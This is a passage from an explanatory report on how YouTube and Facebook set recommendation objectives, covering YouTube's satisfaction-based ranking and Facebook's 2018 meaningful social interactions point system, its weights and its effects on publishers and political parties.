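where rₜ is the immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. If r is just minutes watched, the system learns to recommend whatever leads to more viewing.

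Christakopoulou and colleagues changed the reward r to combine engagement with satisfaction. Only about one in several thousand engagement records came with a survey answer, so they trained part of the network to predict the missing ratings. They did not specify how to combine the two quantities, but multiplying them illustrates the effect. A video with 12 minutes of viewing and a predicted satisfaction of 0.5 gets a reward of 6, while one with 10 minutes and 0.9 gets a higher reward of 9 despite its shorter viewing time.

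The team tested the new reward in the stage that picks candidates for later ranking, against a version that rewarded only engagement. Satisfying experiences increased and unsatisfying ones decreased. Likes also rose, while dislikes and dismissals fell, even though the reward did not include them. Because the system was optimizing its own predictions of satisfaction, it could have raised those predictions by favoring videos the model overrated. The changes in likes and dislikes are some evidence that viewers did prefer the results. Of the published experiments, this comes closest to testing what happens when a large platform adds survey-based satisfaction to its objective. The team published the work again in 2025 as *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*.

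The method had reached YouTube by 2024. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system that YouTube launched first on the page where people watch videos, then on the homepage and in Shorts, its feed of short videos. Its main reward is user satisfaction with what they watch, measured in a similar way to the 2021 experiment. Until then, YouTube had combined its predictions with a formula that engineers designed and software tuned. The new system uses a small neural network to learn how to combine them. Leaving aside secondary objectives, it ranks each video by

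score = [p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave))] × (R(click) − R(leave))

The first factor compares the chance that a viewer who looks at the video will click on it with the chance that they will leave the page. The second is the future satisfaction the system predicts after a click, minus R(leave), the future satisfaction it predicts if the viewer leaves. Subtracting R(leave) matters because someone who leaves may find a better video on the homepage.

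Wu and colleagues tested this by setting R(leave) to zero. Satisfaction from the watch page's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, but the main measure of satisfaction fell by 0.46%. A team responsible only for that page would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

The first version of the new system raised long-term satisfaction, as YouTube measured it, by 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04% to 0.38%. A better model of how people move through a list of videos added 0.66%. But the experiments lasted only weeks, and the system learned from viewing over the previous few days. YouTube's test of demoting tabloid videos had shown a loss after three weeks and a gain after three months, so these experiments were too short to establish a long-term effect.

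### When false videos satisfy viewers

Better predictions don't help when viewers are satisfied by something false. Goodrow acknowledged this in 2017, saying YouTube would love it if surveys pushed down videos claiming the moon landings never happened, but that people report satisfaction with all sorts of things. If viewers rated such a video among the best they had seen that week, the system would recommend it and similar videos more widely. In 2021 he made the same point about videos claiming the Earth is flat.

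Goodrow also argued that few viewers want this material. In YouTube's surveys, "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, satisfied only a very small portion of viewers, and flat-earth videos got far fewer views on average than those saying the Earth is round. But a personalized system can recommend a video to the people likely to enjoy it, even if the average viewer wouldn't. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that extremist videos are often popular with their own audiences. She pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, whose five most recent videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes.

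YouTube responded by adding quality scores that can override satisfaction. Human evaluators judge whether a video delivers on its promise, what expertise it requires, and the reputation of the speaker and channel. They also assess whether it is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful, and doctors and other experts help with health topics. YouTube trains models on these judgments and applies them to videos across the site. The models raise authoritative sources on news and information topics and demote videos they classify as borderline. Software could not easily replace human judgment at the time. Reza Zadeh, whose company sold video-analysis software, said in 2019 that such software could find every video about the moon landing but struggled to tell whether a video was denying it.

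YouTube demotes borderline videos even for viewers who would have given them five stars. The company also had commercial reasons for this, since many advertisers didn't want to appear beside such videos.

YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019. It reported that US watch time on these videos fell 70%, counting only those recommended from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. By March 2021 it had extended the policy to every market where it operated, according to a YouTube leaflet. The 70% figure doesn't cover borderline videos that people could still find through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites. YouTube also decided which videos counted as borderline and did not publish the number of hours watched before or after the change.

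In 2021, Goodrow said that borderline videos watched through recommendations made up well below 1% of viewing, and YouTube's goal was to bring this below 0.5% of all views. At a billion hours of viewing a day, 0.5% would be 5 million hours a day if borderline views were of average length.

### What outsiders can check

YouTube does not publish the weight it gives to predicted satisfaction, the accuracy of its predictions, or the satisfaction scores of individual videos, and it has not published a response rate for its surveys. The 2% response rate in Google's research may come from YouTube, but the researchers didn't identify the platform. That rate is compatible with the 2017 report that YouTube surveyed nearly 10% of users, because it measures the share of surveys that people answered, not the share of users surveyed.

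Researchers outside the company can't easily fill these gaps. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* explains that they have to rely on viewing histories donated by volunteers or on recommendations collected automatically. Neither reveals how YouTube predicts a viewer would rate a video.

Outside researchers can test YouTube's feedback buttons more easily than its satisfaction survey, because YouTube chooses whom to survey and which video to ask about. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, created automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of similar recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of them from the homepage, but had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. In a separate survey of 300 US adults, 44% didn't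 know the button existed.

There is no good public evidence that creators have gamed the satisfaction signal. The closest reports are about viewers. Bergen and Shaw wrote that people sometimes coordinated negative survey responses and dislikes to sabotage videos. Their example was YouTube's own 2018 year-in-review video, which huge numbers of people disliked to protest the company's policies toward creators, but they gave no figures for the surveys. They also reported that devoted fans tend to give glowing survey responses, though fans may simply like the videos.

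Marketers advise creators about satisfaction ratings. CreatorSignal's *YouTube's Satisfaction Algorithm*, for example, tells them that a video people watch but rate three stars won't produce the positive signal that drives recommendations. This shows that marketers know about the four-star cutoff, but not that anyone has found a way to raise predicted ratings without making better videos. Creators who tried would have trouble learning what worked, because they can see how long people watch their videos but not the ratings YouTube predicts. Because those predictions are secret, people outside YouTube would also have trouble detecting successful manipulation.

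## Facebook designs the meaningful social interactions metric, 2017 to 2018

Facebook, like YouTube, was already asking people to rate what it showed them. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) described a daily survey in which tens of thousands of people rated posts from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see them. Zhang and Chen, both Facebook engineers, acknowledged that likes, clicks, comments and shares didn't always capture what mattered most to people. But in November 2017, the company chose meaningful social interactions (MSI), which is still a measure of engagement, over the star ratings as the new goal for News Feed, its main ranked feed.

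### Why Facebook changed its goal

On January 11, 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing the product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions." As Fortune reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'* (2018), he wrote that watching videos and reading news were too often "just a passive experience." He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and some measures of engagement to fall, but he thought the remaining time would be more valuable.

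Ginsberg and Burke (2017), who both worked at Facebook, had set out the research behind this argument a month earlier in *Hard Questions*. They cited a University of Michigan experiment that randomly assigned some students to spend 10 minutes reading Facebook and others to post or talk to friends there. By the end of the day, the readers were in a worse mood than the others. In a study by Facebook and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The benefits were greater when they talked with close friends.

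This research supported a narrower metric than the one Facebook built. Ginsberg and Burke wrote that broadcasting status updates wasn't enough and that people had to interact one-on-one. They also cited a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, though the study did not determine what caused the link. MSI still gave points for likes and for interactions between strangers.

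Facebook also wanted to reverse a decline in engagement, though it publicized this reason much less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on leaked documents. "Original broadcast" posts, such as a paragraph and photo about a dog that had died, had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried seemed to help. Employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the company had "never really figured out why metrics declined," although the teams that studied the problem suspected that video and other professional content had contributed.

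Outsiders could also see some signs of trouble. TechCentral reported Nielsen data from September 2017 showing that use of Facebook had not grown year over year for the second month in a row. At the end of 2017, Facebook lost daily users in the United States and Canada for the first time, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*.

Zuckerberg acknowledged that the change could also make money, writing in late January that time people spent interacting in News Feed was more profitable than time spent passively watching videos or reading news. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time On Facebook, And Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) quotes his explanation that people will sit through an ad to see something they care about but will skip a viral video they have just come across.

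The two motives are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But the motives call for different measures of success. A company can count comments, but it has to ask people whether they feel better. MSI measured commenting directly, but measured well-being only to the extent that the interactions it counted made people feel better.

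### What Facebook announced

Zuckerberg's post was about the goal for product teams. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, explained the ranking change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. He wrote that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about and show those posts higher. His examples were a friend asking for advice or travel recommendations, and a news article or video that prompted a lot of discussion. Facebook would also rank posts from friends and family above public content.

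Space in the feed is limited, so Mosseri warned publishers and businesses that they might lose reach, video watch time and traffic to their sites. Pages whose posts people generally didn't react to or comment on could lose the most. He said live videos drew six times as many interactions on average as regular ones. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait," posts that goad people into commenting, because it did not consider such comments meaningful.

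Publishers could therefore learn from the announcement which kind of response Facebook would reward. They also had many ways to seek that response, because a post can provoke a long argument without asking anyone to comment.

Mosseri's statement listed likes, comments and shares among the signals that Facebook already used to rank posts, and a spokeswoman later told CNN that MSI had not been a "sea change." Facebook did change how much each action counted, how much it mattered who took part, and the metric it used to judge News Feed. Mosseri described the move to CNN as a "rebalancing," since the company had been "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend on our platform."

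### Setting the weights in a month

*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article by Metz, gives the most detailed public account of how Facebook chose the weights, drawing on an internal note of December 21, 2017. The News Feed team had adopted its new goal in November and wanted a first version of the metric by the end of the year. That left little more than a month to decide, using surveys and experiments, how much a comment should count compared with a like.

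Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. The answers let the company compare close friends with acquaintances, and comments with shares. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, so Facebook adjusted how much an interaction counted based on the relationship between the people involved.

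The survey questions were about kinds of feedback, not particular comments. Someone who says that comments from friends are meaningful is probably thinking of a typical friendly comment, so the answer reveals little about an insult from the same friend. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, made a related criticism to Metz. She noted that the document contained no mention of asking people about the words, pictures or videos they posted or the comments they might leave.

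In another survey, reported in *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction. The meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or tangible impact. The length of a comment is a poor guide to which of these effects, if any, it has.

The experiments tested how feedback affects the person who receives it. Facebook arranged for some posts to get slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. Analysts then used the results to predict how many additional original posts people would write after receiving a given number of likes, comments and reactions.

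An example with invented numbers shows how such results could become weights. Suppose 10,000 people each receive one extra like and together write 20 more posts the following week than a comparison group. Another 10,000 people each receive one extra comment and together write 600 more. On average, an extra comment led to 30 times as many additional posts as an extra like, so if a like were worth 1 point, a comment would be worth 30.

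An experiment that adds comments to some posts and not others can separate the effect of the comments from the other differences between people who receive many comments and people who receive few. But this method measures the effect on future posting, which is not the same as how meaningful the comments were. Someone whose dog has died may treasure ten kind comments and then post nothing for months, yet those comments would score lower on this measure than critical ones that prompt someone else to post a reply the same evening.

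The experiments also measured only the poster's response, not whether the commenter was glad to have commented or whether other people enjoyed reading the exchange. The poster's response was a sensible thing to study for a company worried about the decline in original posts. But the results were much weaker evidence for Zuckerberg's argument about well-being, especially since Ginsberg and Burke had reported that broadcasting more posts was not enough to make people feel better.

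The final weights did not always match the survey results. Many people placed a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the person sharing and that person's friends. MSI still gave a plain reshare as many points as an emoji reaction, and a reshare with enough added text as many as a long comment. Facebook may have been counting the value of the conversation a reshare starts, but the survey ratings do not explain the high weight.

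One of the ratios also predates the metric's launch. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2017 Facebook's ranking algorithm began treating an emoji reaction as five times as valuable as a like. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the higher weight was a way to signal that a post had made a stronger emotional impression. The work in November and December may therefore have kept an existing ratio instead of deriving a new one.

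Outsiders can't check the calculations in full. Gizmodo's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, includes three notes from an internal series about the metric but omits two others because they contained sensitive information about Meta.

### The point system

MSI gives each interaction a number of points and multiplies it by a figure for the relationship between the people involved. The total is

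MSI = Σⱼ points(aⱼ) × m(rⱼ)

where aⱼ is the type of interaction j, rⱼ is the relationship between the two people, and m is the multiplier for that relationship. Facebook used these points in the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 or 30 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

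The two main accounts give the same figures for everything in the table except event RSVPs. Metz gives 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz give 30 and separately list a reply to an invitation at 5. The accounts may be based on different versions of the table.

Facebook multiplied the points for interactions between members of the same group by 0.5, and for those between strangers by 0.3. A long comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, the same as nine likes at full value.

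A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. The rule measured length and variety of wording instead of meaning, so "You should be ashamed of yourself" would qualify but "Congratulations, Grandma!" would not.

The next table applies the points to two invented posts. It assumes that interactions between friends have a multiplier of 1.

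| | Family photo, among friends | Argument, among strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 60 (60 points) | 0 |
| Angry reactions | 0 | 40 (200 points) |
| Long comments | 4 (120 points) | 30 (900 points) |
| Total before multiplier | 180 | 1,100 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 0.3 |
| MSI | 180 | 330 |

The posts attracted similar numbers of interactions, 64 and 70, but the argument scores almost twice as much as the family photo, even with the lower multiplier for strangers. The family photo would score higher only if that multiplier fell below about 0.16. The argument would still score higher if angry reactions were worth no points, because its comments alone are worth 270. If the people arguing were friends, the post would receive the full 1,100 points.

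The calculation did not distinguish hostile comments from kind ones, so thirty long insults would score the same as thirty long messages of sympathy from strangers. An angry reaction also counted the same as a "love" reaction. Publishers and political parties soon noticed how well arguments performed, and Facebook later changed several of the weights.

### From points to a ranked feed

The points in the table were a goal metric, which Facebook calculated from past interactions. It ranked posts using predictions of the same kinds of interactions, as Mosseri had announced.

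If the ranking weights had matched the points exactly, the score of a post for one viewer would have been the number of points that viewer was expected to add:

score(u, i) = m × [1 · P(like) + 5 · P(reaction) + 30 · P(long comment) + …]

If a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a cousin's photo and a 1% chance of writing a long comment on it, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. If the same viewer has a 5% chance of reacting angrily to a stranger's political post and a 5% chance of writing a long comment on it, that post scores (0.25 + 1.50) × 0.3 = 0.525. The political post ranks slightly higher, even though the viewer will most likely scroll past it.

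The actual formula included other terms, among them the separate preference for friends and family, which could have put the photo back on top. But the example shows the effect of giving a rare action a high weight. In the photo's score, a 1% chance of a long comment counts for more than a 20% chance of a like, so the ranking depends heavily on how well the model distinguishes a 1% chance from a 2% chance. Posts that provoke people are among the easiest to identify as likely to draw comments.

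A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had tested MSI at three strengths on some users before launch. She described this as standard practice for a ranking change. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, thought a change on this scale called for "thousands of different ways of testing it," because Facebook was in effect rewiring the whole network.

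### Effects on activity and time spent

MSI produced the results Facebook needed, at least at first. According to an internal research note from November 2019 that Metz describes, it was "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018. Likes, comments and other interactions between users rose, as did revenue and the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz describe tests from August 2018 in which MSI mostly improved the number of daily users and slowed the "free fall" in comments.

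An experiment can show that a new ranking increased comments even while commenting is declining, because it compares people who have the new ranking with people who don't. Suppose people without it write 10% fewer comments than a year earlier, while people with it write 6% fewer. For every 100 comments the year before, the groups now write 90 and 94, so the experiment would show that MSI raised comments by about 4%. Neither article reports whether original posts recovered, even though Facebook had set MSI's weights partly by studying what makes people write them.

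The accounts of time spent are harder to reconcile. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But the 2019 note lists time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that MSI increased. Both could be true if people spent more time in the feed and less in other parts of Facebook, such as its video section. The results may also come from different tests or months. Without the figures, it isn't possible to say which explanation is right.

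A better-known figure, which has little to do with MSI, comes from Facebook's results for the last quarter of 2017. Facebook (2018) announced that it had reduced the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. That was roughly 5% of all time spent, or about two minutes a day for each of its 1.40 billion daily users. Facebook had made those changes before it announced the new ranking in January, so the January change can't have caused the drop. The reduction does show that the company was willing to give up some viewing time, at least while its advertising revenue was growing by 48% a year.

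### Effects on satisfaction and well-being

Zuckerberg had promised that time on Facebook would become more valuable to people, and Facebook surveyed users to check whether it had. In 2018, Facebook compared users who had MSI ranking with a holdout group that kept the old ranking. MSI ranking raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%, according to leaked documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If 20,000 out of 100,000 people would have given that rating under the old system, about 20,100 would under the new one. Facebook has enough users to detect a difference that small, but few users would notice it.

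Facebook's other results on satisfaction were weaker still. It asked large samples of people whether they were satisfied with their feeds, whether the posts were relevant, and whether they saw the people who were important to them. The effects of MSI on their answers were either not statistically significant or barely significant. The last question matters most, because the announced purpose of the change was to bring people closer to friends and family.

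Facebook also tested the claim about well-being directly. In 2018 it surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and a group that had been without the recent changes for six months.

The survey was large enough for its result to be informative. If Facebook had surveyed 50,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 0.012 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). With only 5,000 people in the holdout, the margin would have been about 0.028. Cunningham and colleagues report that even significant ranking changes typically move broad measures like well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so Facebook could probably have detected an average effect near the top of that range but could have missed a much smaller one.

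The comparison could also miss benefits that reached both groups. People in the holdout had friends on the new system, and if those friends commented more, people in the holdout would have received some of the extra comments. Ginsberg and Burke had argued that receiving comments from friends helped people feel better. An average can also hide a benefit to some people and harm to others. The survey is still the most direct test of Facebook's public case for MSI, and its results did not support that case.

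Over the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined, Hagey and Horwitz report. This finding and the rise in top satisfaction ratings can both be true. People who say their feed has become worse are comparing it with what they remember, and they may be reacting to changes other than MSI. The holdout comparison isolates the ranking change, but a small increase in the number of very satisfied people doesn't rule out an increase in the number of dissatisfied ones.

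One part of the design, the relationship multipliers, had support from what people said they valued. An internal memo reported that content shared by close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances and that users found it more meaningful. This agrees with the survey of 69,000 people, who had cared most about whom they interacted with. According to Hagey and Horwitz, however, the heavy weight on comments and reshares more than offset these benefits. The points for comments and reshares depended more on what people did than on what they said they valued.

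### Losses in India

The effects also varied by country. In April 2018, three months after the launch, Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. The company concluded that it could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and showing more recommended videos. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries for what it called a "more balanced strategy" of MSI and video.

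Metz does not report why Indian users left. People there may have used Facebook more for entertainment and less for keeping up with friends, so a feed with fewer public videos gave them less reason to open it. Zuckerman made a similar point about Myanmar, where people treated Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network. Before launch, Facebook had surveyed people in only five countries, and it had asked them about feedback from other people but not whether they came to Facebook for it.

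The Indian result also complicated the distinction between passive and meaningful use. Facebook had demoted video partly because it regarded watching as passive, but it brought video back when daily use fell. It based that decision on retention, which shows that people wanted to come back but doesn't show that the videos made them feel better.

MSI had increased use in some cases, but in early 2019 the ranking staff decided that it was no longer an effective way to increase sessions and that improving the ranking of public content would work better.

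## How publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's metric, 2018 to 2019

In the fall of 2018, most of a year after Facebook changed its News Feed, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that publishers' most divisive material was going viral, which gave them a reason to produce more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying." It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. News videos and articles about self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed.

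Hagey and Horwitz, quoting the email from leaked documents, report that Peretti also complained about the success of junk science, "extremely disturbing news" and gross images. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, because BuzzFeed had built its business on posts that spread through Facebook, and he chose the example himself. But he was also admitting something unflattering about his own company in a private email. The email is good evidence that BuzzFeed felt the pressure, but much weaker evidence of how much BuzzFeed changed its content or what other publishers did.

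### Two ways a feed becomes more divisive

The ranking model can rank divisive posts higher when publishers were already making them. Publishers can also notice which posts do well and make more like them. The invented figures below separate the two effects for a publisher that makes 100 posts a week.

| | Divisive posts | Other posts | Views per divisive post | Views per other post | Divisive share of views |
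|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 20 | 80 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| New ranking, same posts | 20 | 80 | 2,000 | 800 | 38% |
| New ranking, publisher adapts | 40 | 60 | 2,000 | 800 | 63% |

The new ranking nearly doubles the divisive share of views before the publisher changes anything. If the publisher then doubles its output of divisive posts, that share rises to 63% and total views rise from 104,000 to 128,000. A publisher that doesn't adapt gets almost a fifth fewer views than it could have.

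Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, built a mathematical model of the ranking effect alone, with a fixed supply of news. Each click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and each click followed by a share or a like adds a further η. Counting both actions as shares,

popularity = clicks + η × shares

The platform ranks articles by popularity, and people are more likely to click on articles that rank high. Readers with more extreme views are more likely to share. Suppose two articles each get 100 clicks, and 5 readers share the moderate one while 20 share the partisan one. The articles tie if shares carry no weight (η = 0), but if each share counts as much as five clicks (η = 5), the partisan article leads by 200 to 125, moves up the page and gets more clicks.

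Germano and colleagues treat Facebook's 2018 change as an increase in η. In their model, a higher η raises engagement, misinformation and polarization, even though nobody writes anything new. This result depends on extreme readers sharing more than moderate ones. When everyone is equally likely to share, as might happen with restaurant reviews, a higher η can help good information rise.

Sharing mattered especially to publishers. According to an internal document that Germano and colleagues quote, a user's like on a post by a newspaper or a politician added nothing to MSI. Publishers contributed to MSI mainly by posting things that people would reshare for their friends to discuss. Facebook predicted these later interactions with a term called downstream MSI.

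### The memo on outrage

In November 2018 a Facebook researcher looked at posts linking to BuzzFeed and found that those with more negative comments got more clicks. The researcher then examined 13 other popular publishers and domains and concluded that the problem extended far beyond BuzzFeed. Metz describes the resulting memo, titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?"

Clicks bring readers to a publisher's own site, where the publisher can show them ads. MSI's point table included comments but not clicks. If posts that angered people also brought in more readers, publishers had a financial reason to make them, whatever Facebook intended its points to measure.

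However, reach could explain the correlation. A post that reaches a million people will usually get more clicks and more comments, both negative and friendly, than one that reaches a thousand. To show that anger itself led to more clicks, the researcher would have had to compare posts with similar reach, or look at the share of comments that were negative instead of their number. Metz does not report whether the researcher did either.

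The memo also dealt mostly with what publishers would do. It predicted that some would "do the right thing" while others would maximize profits at the expense of their audience's well-being, and it compared Facebook's choice to feeding users fast food. A Facebook employee wrote the memo, so it doesn't share Peretti's commercial bias, but it analyzed an incentive and didn't measure how many publishers had responded.

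Hostility may not always draw engagement. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a later experiment on X, reports that political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but that posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity got no more than moderate political posts. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and X is a different platform. If the same were true on Facebook, MSI might have favored politics in general more than hostile politics in particular.

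### What political parties told Facebook

The most direct accounts of people changing what they posted came from political parties. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers described what parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the ranking change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. These parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works." The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

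The parties told Facebook that engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had fallen dramatically, so they had to publish far more negative material to be seen. Some European parties said they had moved their policy positions toward what did well on the platform.

The best-known figure, the Polish one, is an estimate by the staff of one unnamed party. Neither Hagey and Horwitz nor Metz reports that anyone counted the posts. The percentage of negative posts could also have risen without any increase in their number. A party that published 50 positive and 50 negative posts a month would reach 80% negative if it cut its positive posts to 12 or 13 and still published 50 negative ones.

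Parties also have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and campaigns were ready to attribute any change in their results to Facebook. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, said his political videos began doing worse in mid-2017, months before MSI existed. He believed Facebook's talk of a "healthy" platform was cover for reducing the spread of conservative videos.

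Still, parties in several countries gave Facebook much the same account, and many of them, including some that had turned sharply negative, said they worried about the long-term effects on democracy. Many parties in Central and Eastern Europe had told Nina Jankowicz, a researcher who studied social media in the region, that the change made it harder to reach their supporters through their Facebook pages. Posts that provoked comments and shares could get them back into people's feeds.

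In the one outside measurement from Spain, Constella Intelligence, a digital security firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish social and political debate rose by 43% over 15 months. This doesn't establish whether Facebook's ranking caused the rise, because the period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in the fall of 2017, which could have produced much of the increase under any ranking system.

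### Which publishers lost traffic

Many publishers complained simply that they were losing readers. According to comScore, BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. ABC News lost 12%, Breitbart lost 46%, and Topix, a news site known for its local forums, lost 53%. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook's change was the final straw after years of shifting policies.

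These figures compare each site only with its own past, so a quieter news season or a drop in search traffic would look the same as a loss caused by Facebook. Comparing Facebook with another platform helps separate these causes. In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) compared referrals (visits that begin with a link on another site) to 136 news sites from Facebook with those from Twitter, where ranking had not changed.

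The study found no detectable loss from the January 2018 change. It estimated a fall of about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19% fall to a 14% rise. This makes a general collapse unlikely but can't rule out losses as large as those at BuzzFeed and ABC News. The data stop in March 2018, only two months after the change, so the study would miss any effect that developed later.

Gruen and Townes found in *Facebook Friends?* that Facebook referrals to nonprofit news organizations generally fell, but by different amounts. The analytics company NewsWhip concluded that publishers had adapted and that Facebook's algorithm change had hurt them less than reported, according to The Drum's *NewsWhip study downplays fears Facebook algorithm change will kill publishers* (2018).

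Changes in engagement varied widely among Italian publishers. EzyInsights' *Facebook News Feed changes in Italy* (2018) compared daily engagement for 16 major news publishers in November 2017 and May 2018. Nine lost engagement, six gained, and one stayed level. *Libero* rose by 46% and *HuffPost Italia* by 41%, while *Il Messaggero* fell by 47%. Italy held a general election in March, between the two measurements, so some of the gains may have come from the campaign. The figures count engagement on Facebook, which can rise while visits to a publisher's site fall.

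### Which publishers gained

A year after the change, NewsWhip found that it had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns, according to Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry … News Feed* (2019). The "angry" reaction dominated many pages. Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as the publisher in second place. An angry reaction doesn't show whether the reader was angry at the article or at the people it described, and Facebook gave it the same points either way.

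Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* provides a more careful test. It uses data that Meta gave researchers on how often Americans saw and shared links to 35 leading news outlets between January 2017 and January 2019. Most of the outlets' reliability scores come from a 2017 public survey.

The less reliable outlets gained about 23% in shares after the change, while the more reliable ones lost about 20%. The dividing line was roughly *USA Today*'s level of reliability. The two groups had followed parallel trends until January 2018 and then diverged. Visits to the same outlets' websites and Google searches for them did not diverge in this way, so a change in the news itself is an unlikely cause.

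Three outlets at the bottom of the reliability scale were an exception and lost shares. Shaw attributes this to a separate update, from about the same time, that favored sources users said they trusted. That update may also explain some of Breitbart's loss of traffic, since its reliability score was similar. A site could therefore lose readers in 2018 because it was too sensational under one update, while slightly more respectable competitors gained from the other.

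Shaw also had a language model rate how divisive some headlines were from 1 to 10, then trained a second model on those ratings to score the rest. Before the change, each additional point was associated with about 860 more shares per article. This association grew stronger afterward, especially at less reliable outlets. This is evidence that divisive articles benefited from the change, but it doesn't show that publishers wrote more of them. The ratings are estimates based on headlines, and Shaw urges more caution about them than about the reliability result.

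Readers as well as publishers may have adapted to the new feed, so Facebook's ranking model may not have produced the whole effect. Shaw estimates that the change roughly doubled the tendency of shared links to reach people whose politics resembled the sharer's. People may be bolder about sharing partisan stories when they expect their audience to agree. In Shaw's data, users became more likely to share articles that matched their politics, even among articles they had already seen.

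Two other studies found patterns that fit the change but couldn't attribute them to it. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes research that found Republican party pages gained an advantage from late 2018, although Democratic parties posted more often. The shift came many months after MSI's launch and close to the midterm elections, and the researchers said they couldn't identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

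In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), Fraxanet, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues compared engagement with news from 2017 to 2020 with changes in Facebook's weights. They could match the 2018 change to the patterns they observed more easily than a 2020 change that reduced the weight on reshares. According to *Fake news and polarization on Facebook*, an article from the Open University of Catalonia, the researchers could not establish a direct causal link.

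### Baiting and recycled posts

The crudest way to collect interactions was to ask for them, which took less skill than provoking an argument. "Vote baiting" means asking people to choose between options, "react baiting" means asking for a like or another reaction, and "share baiting" means asking people to pass a post on. "Comment baiting" means asking for comments, for example by telling people to type "yes" if they love their mother.

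Facebook began demoting such posts on December 18, 2017, a few weeks before it announced MSI. Chiou and Tucker estimate that referrals to news sites then fell by about 14% relative to Twitter, with larger losses at newer sites. The estimate is only weakly significant, and the demotion and the MSI change came too close together to separate their effects cleanly. If the estimate is right, the less publicized demotion reduced traffic to news sites more than the MSI change they complained about. Sites with better search optimization, which Chiou and Tucker treat as a sign of skill with the internet, recovered sooner.

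The demotion applied to posts that contained an explicit request for a response. Peretti's example got 16,000 comments with a headline that contained no such request. A publisher that switched from requesting comments to provoking them would have avoided the demotion and still been rewarded for the comments.

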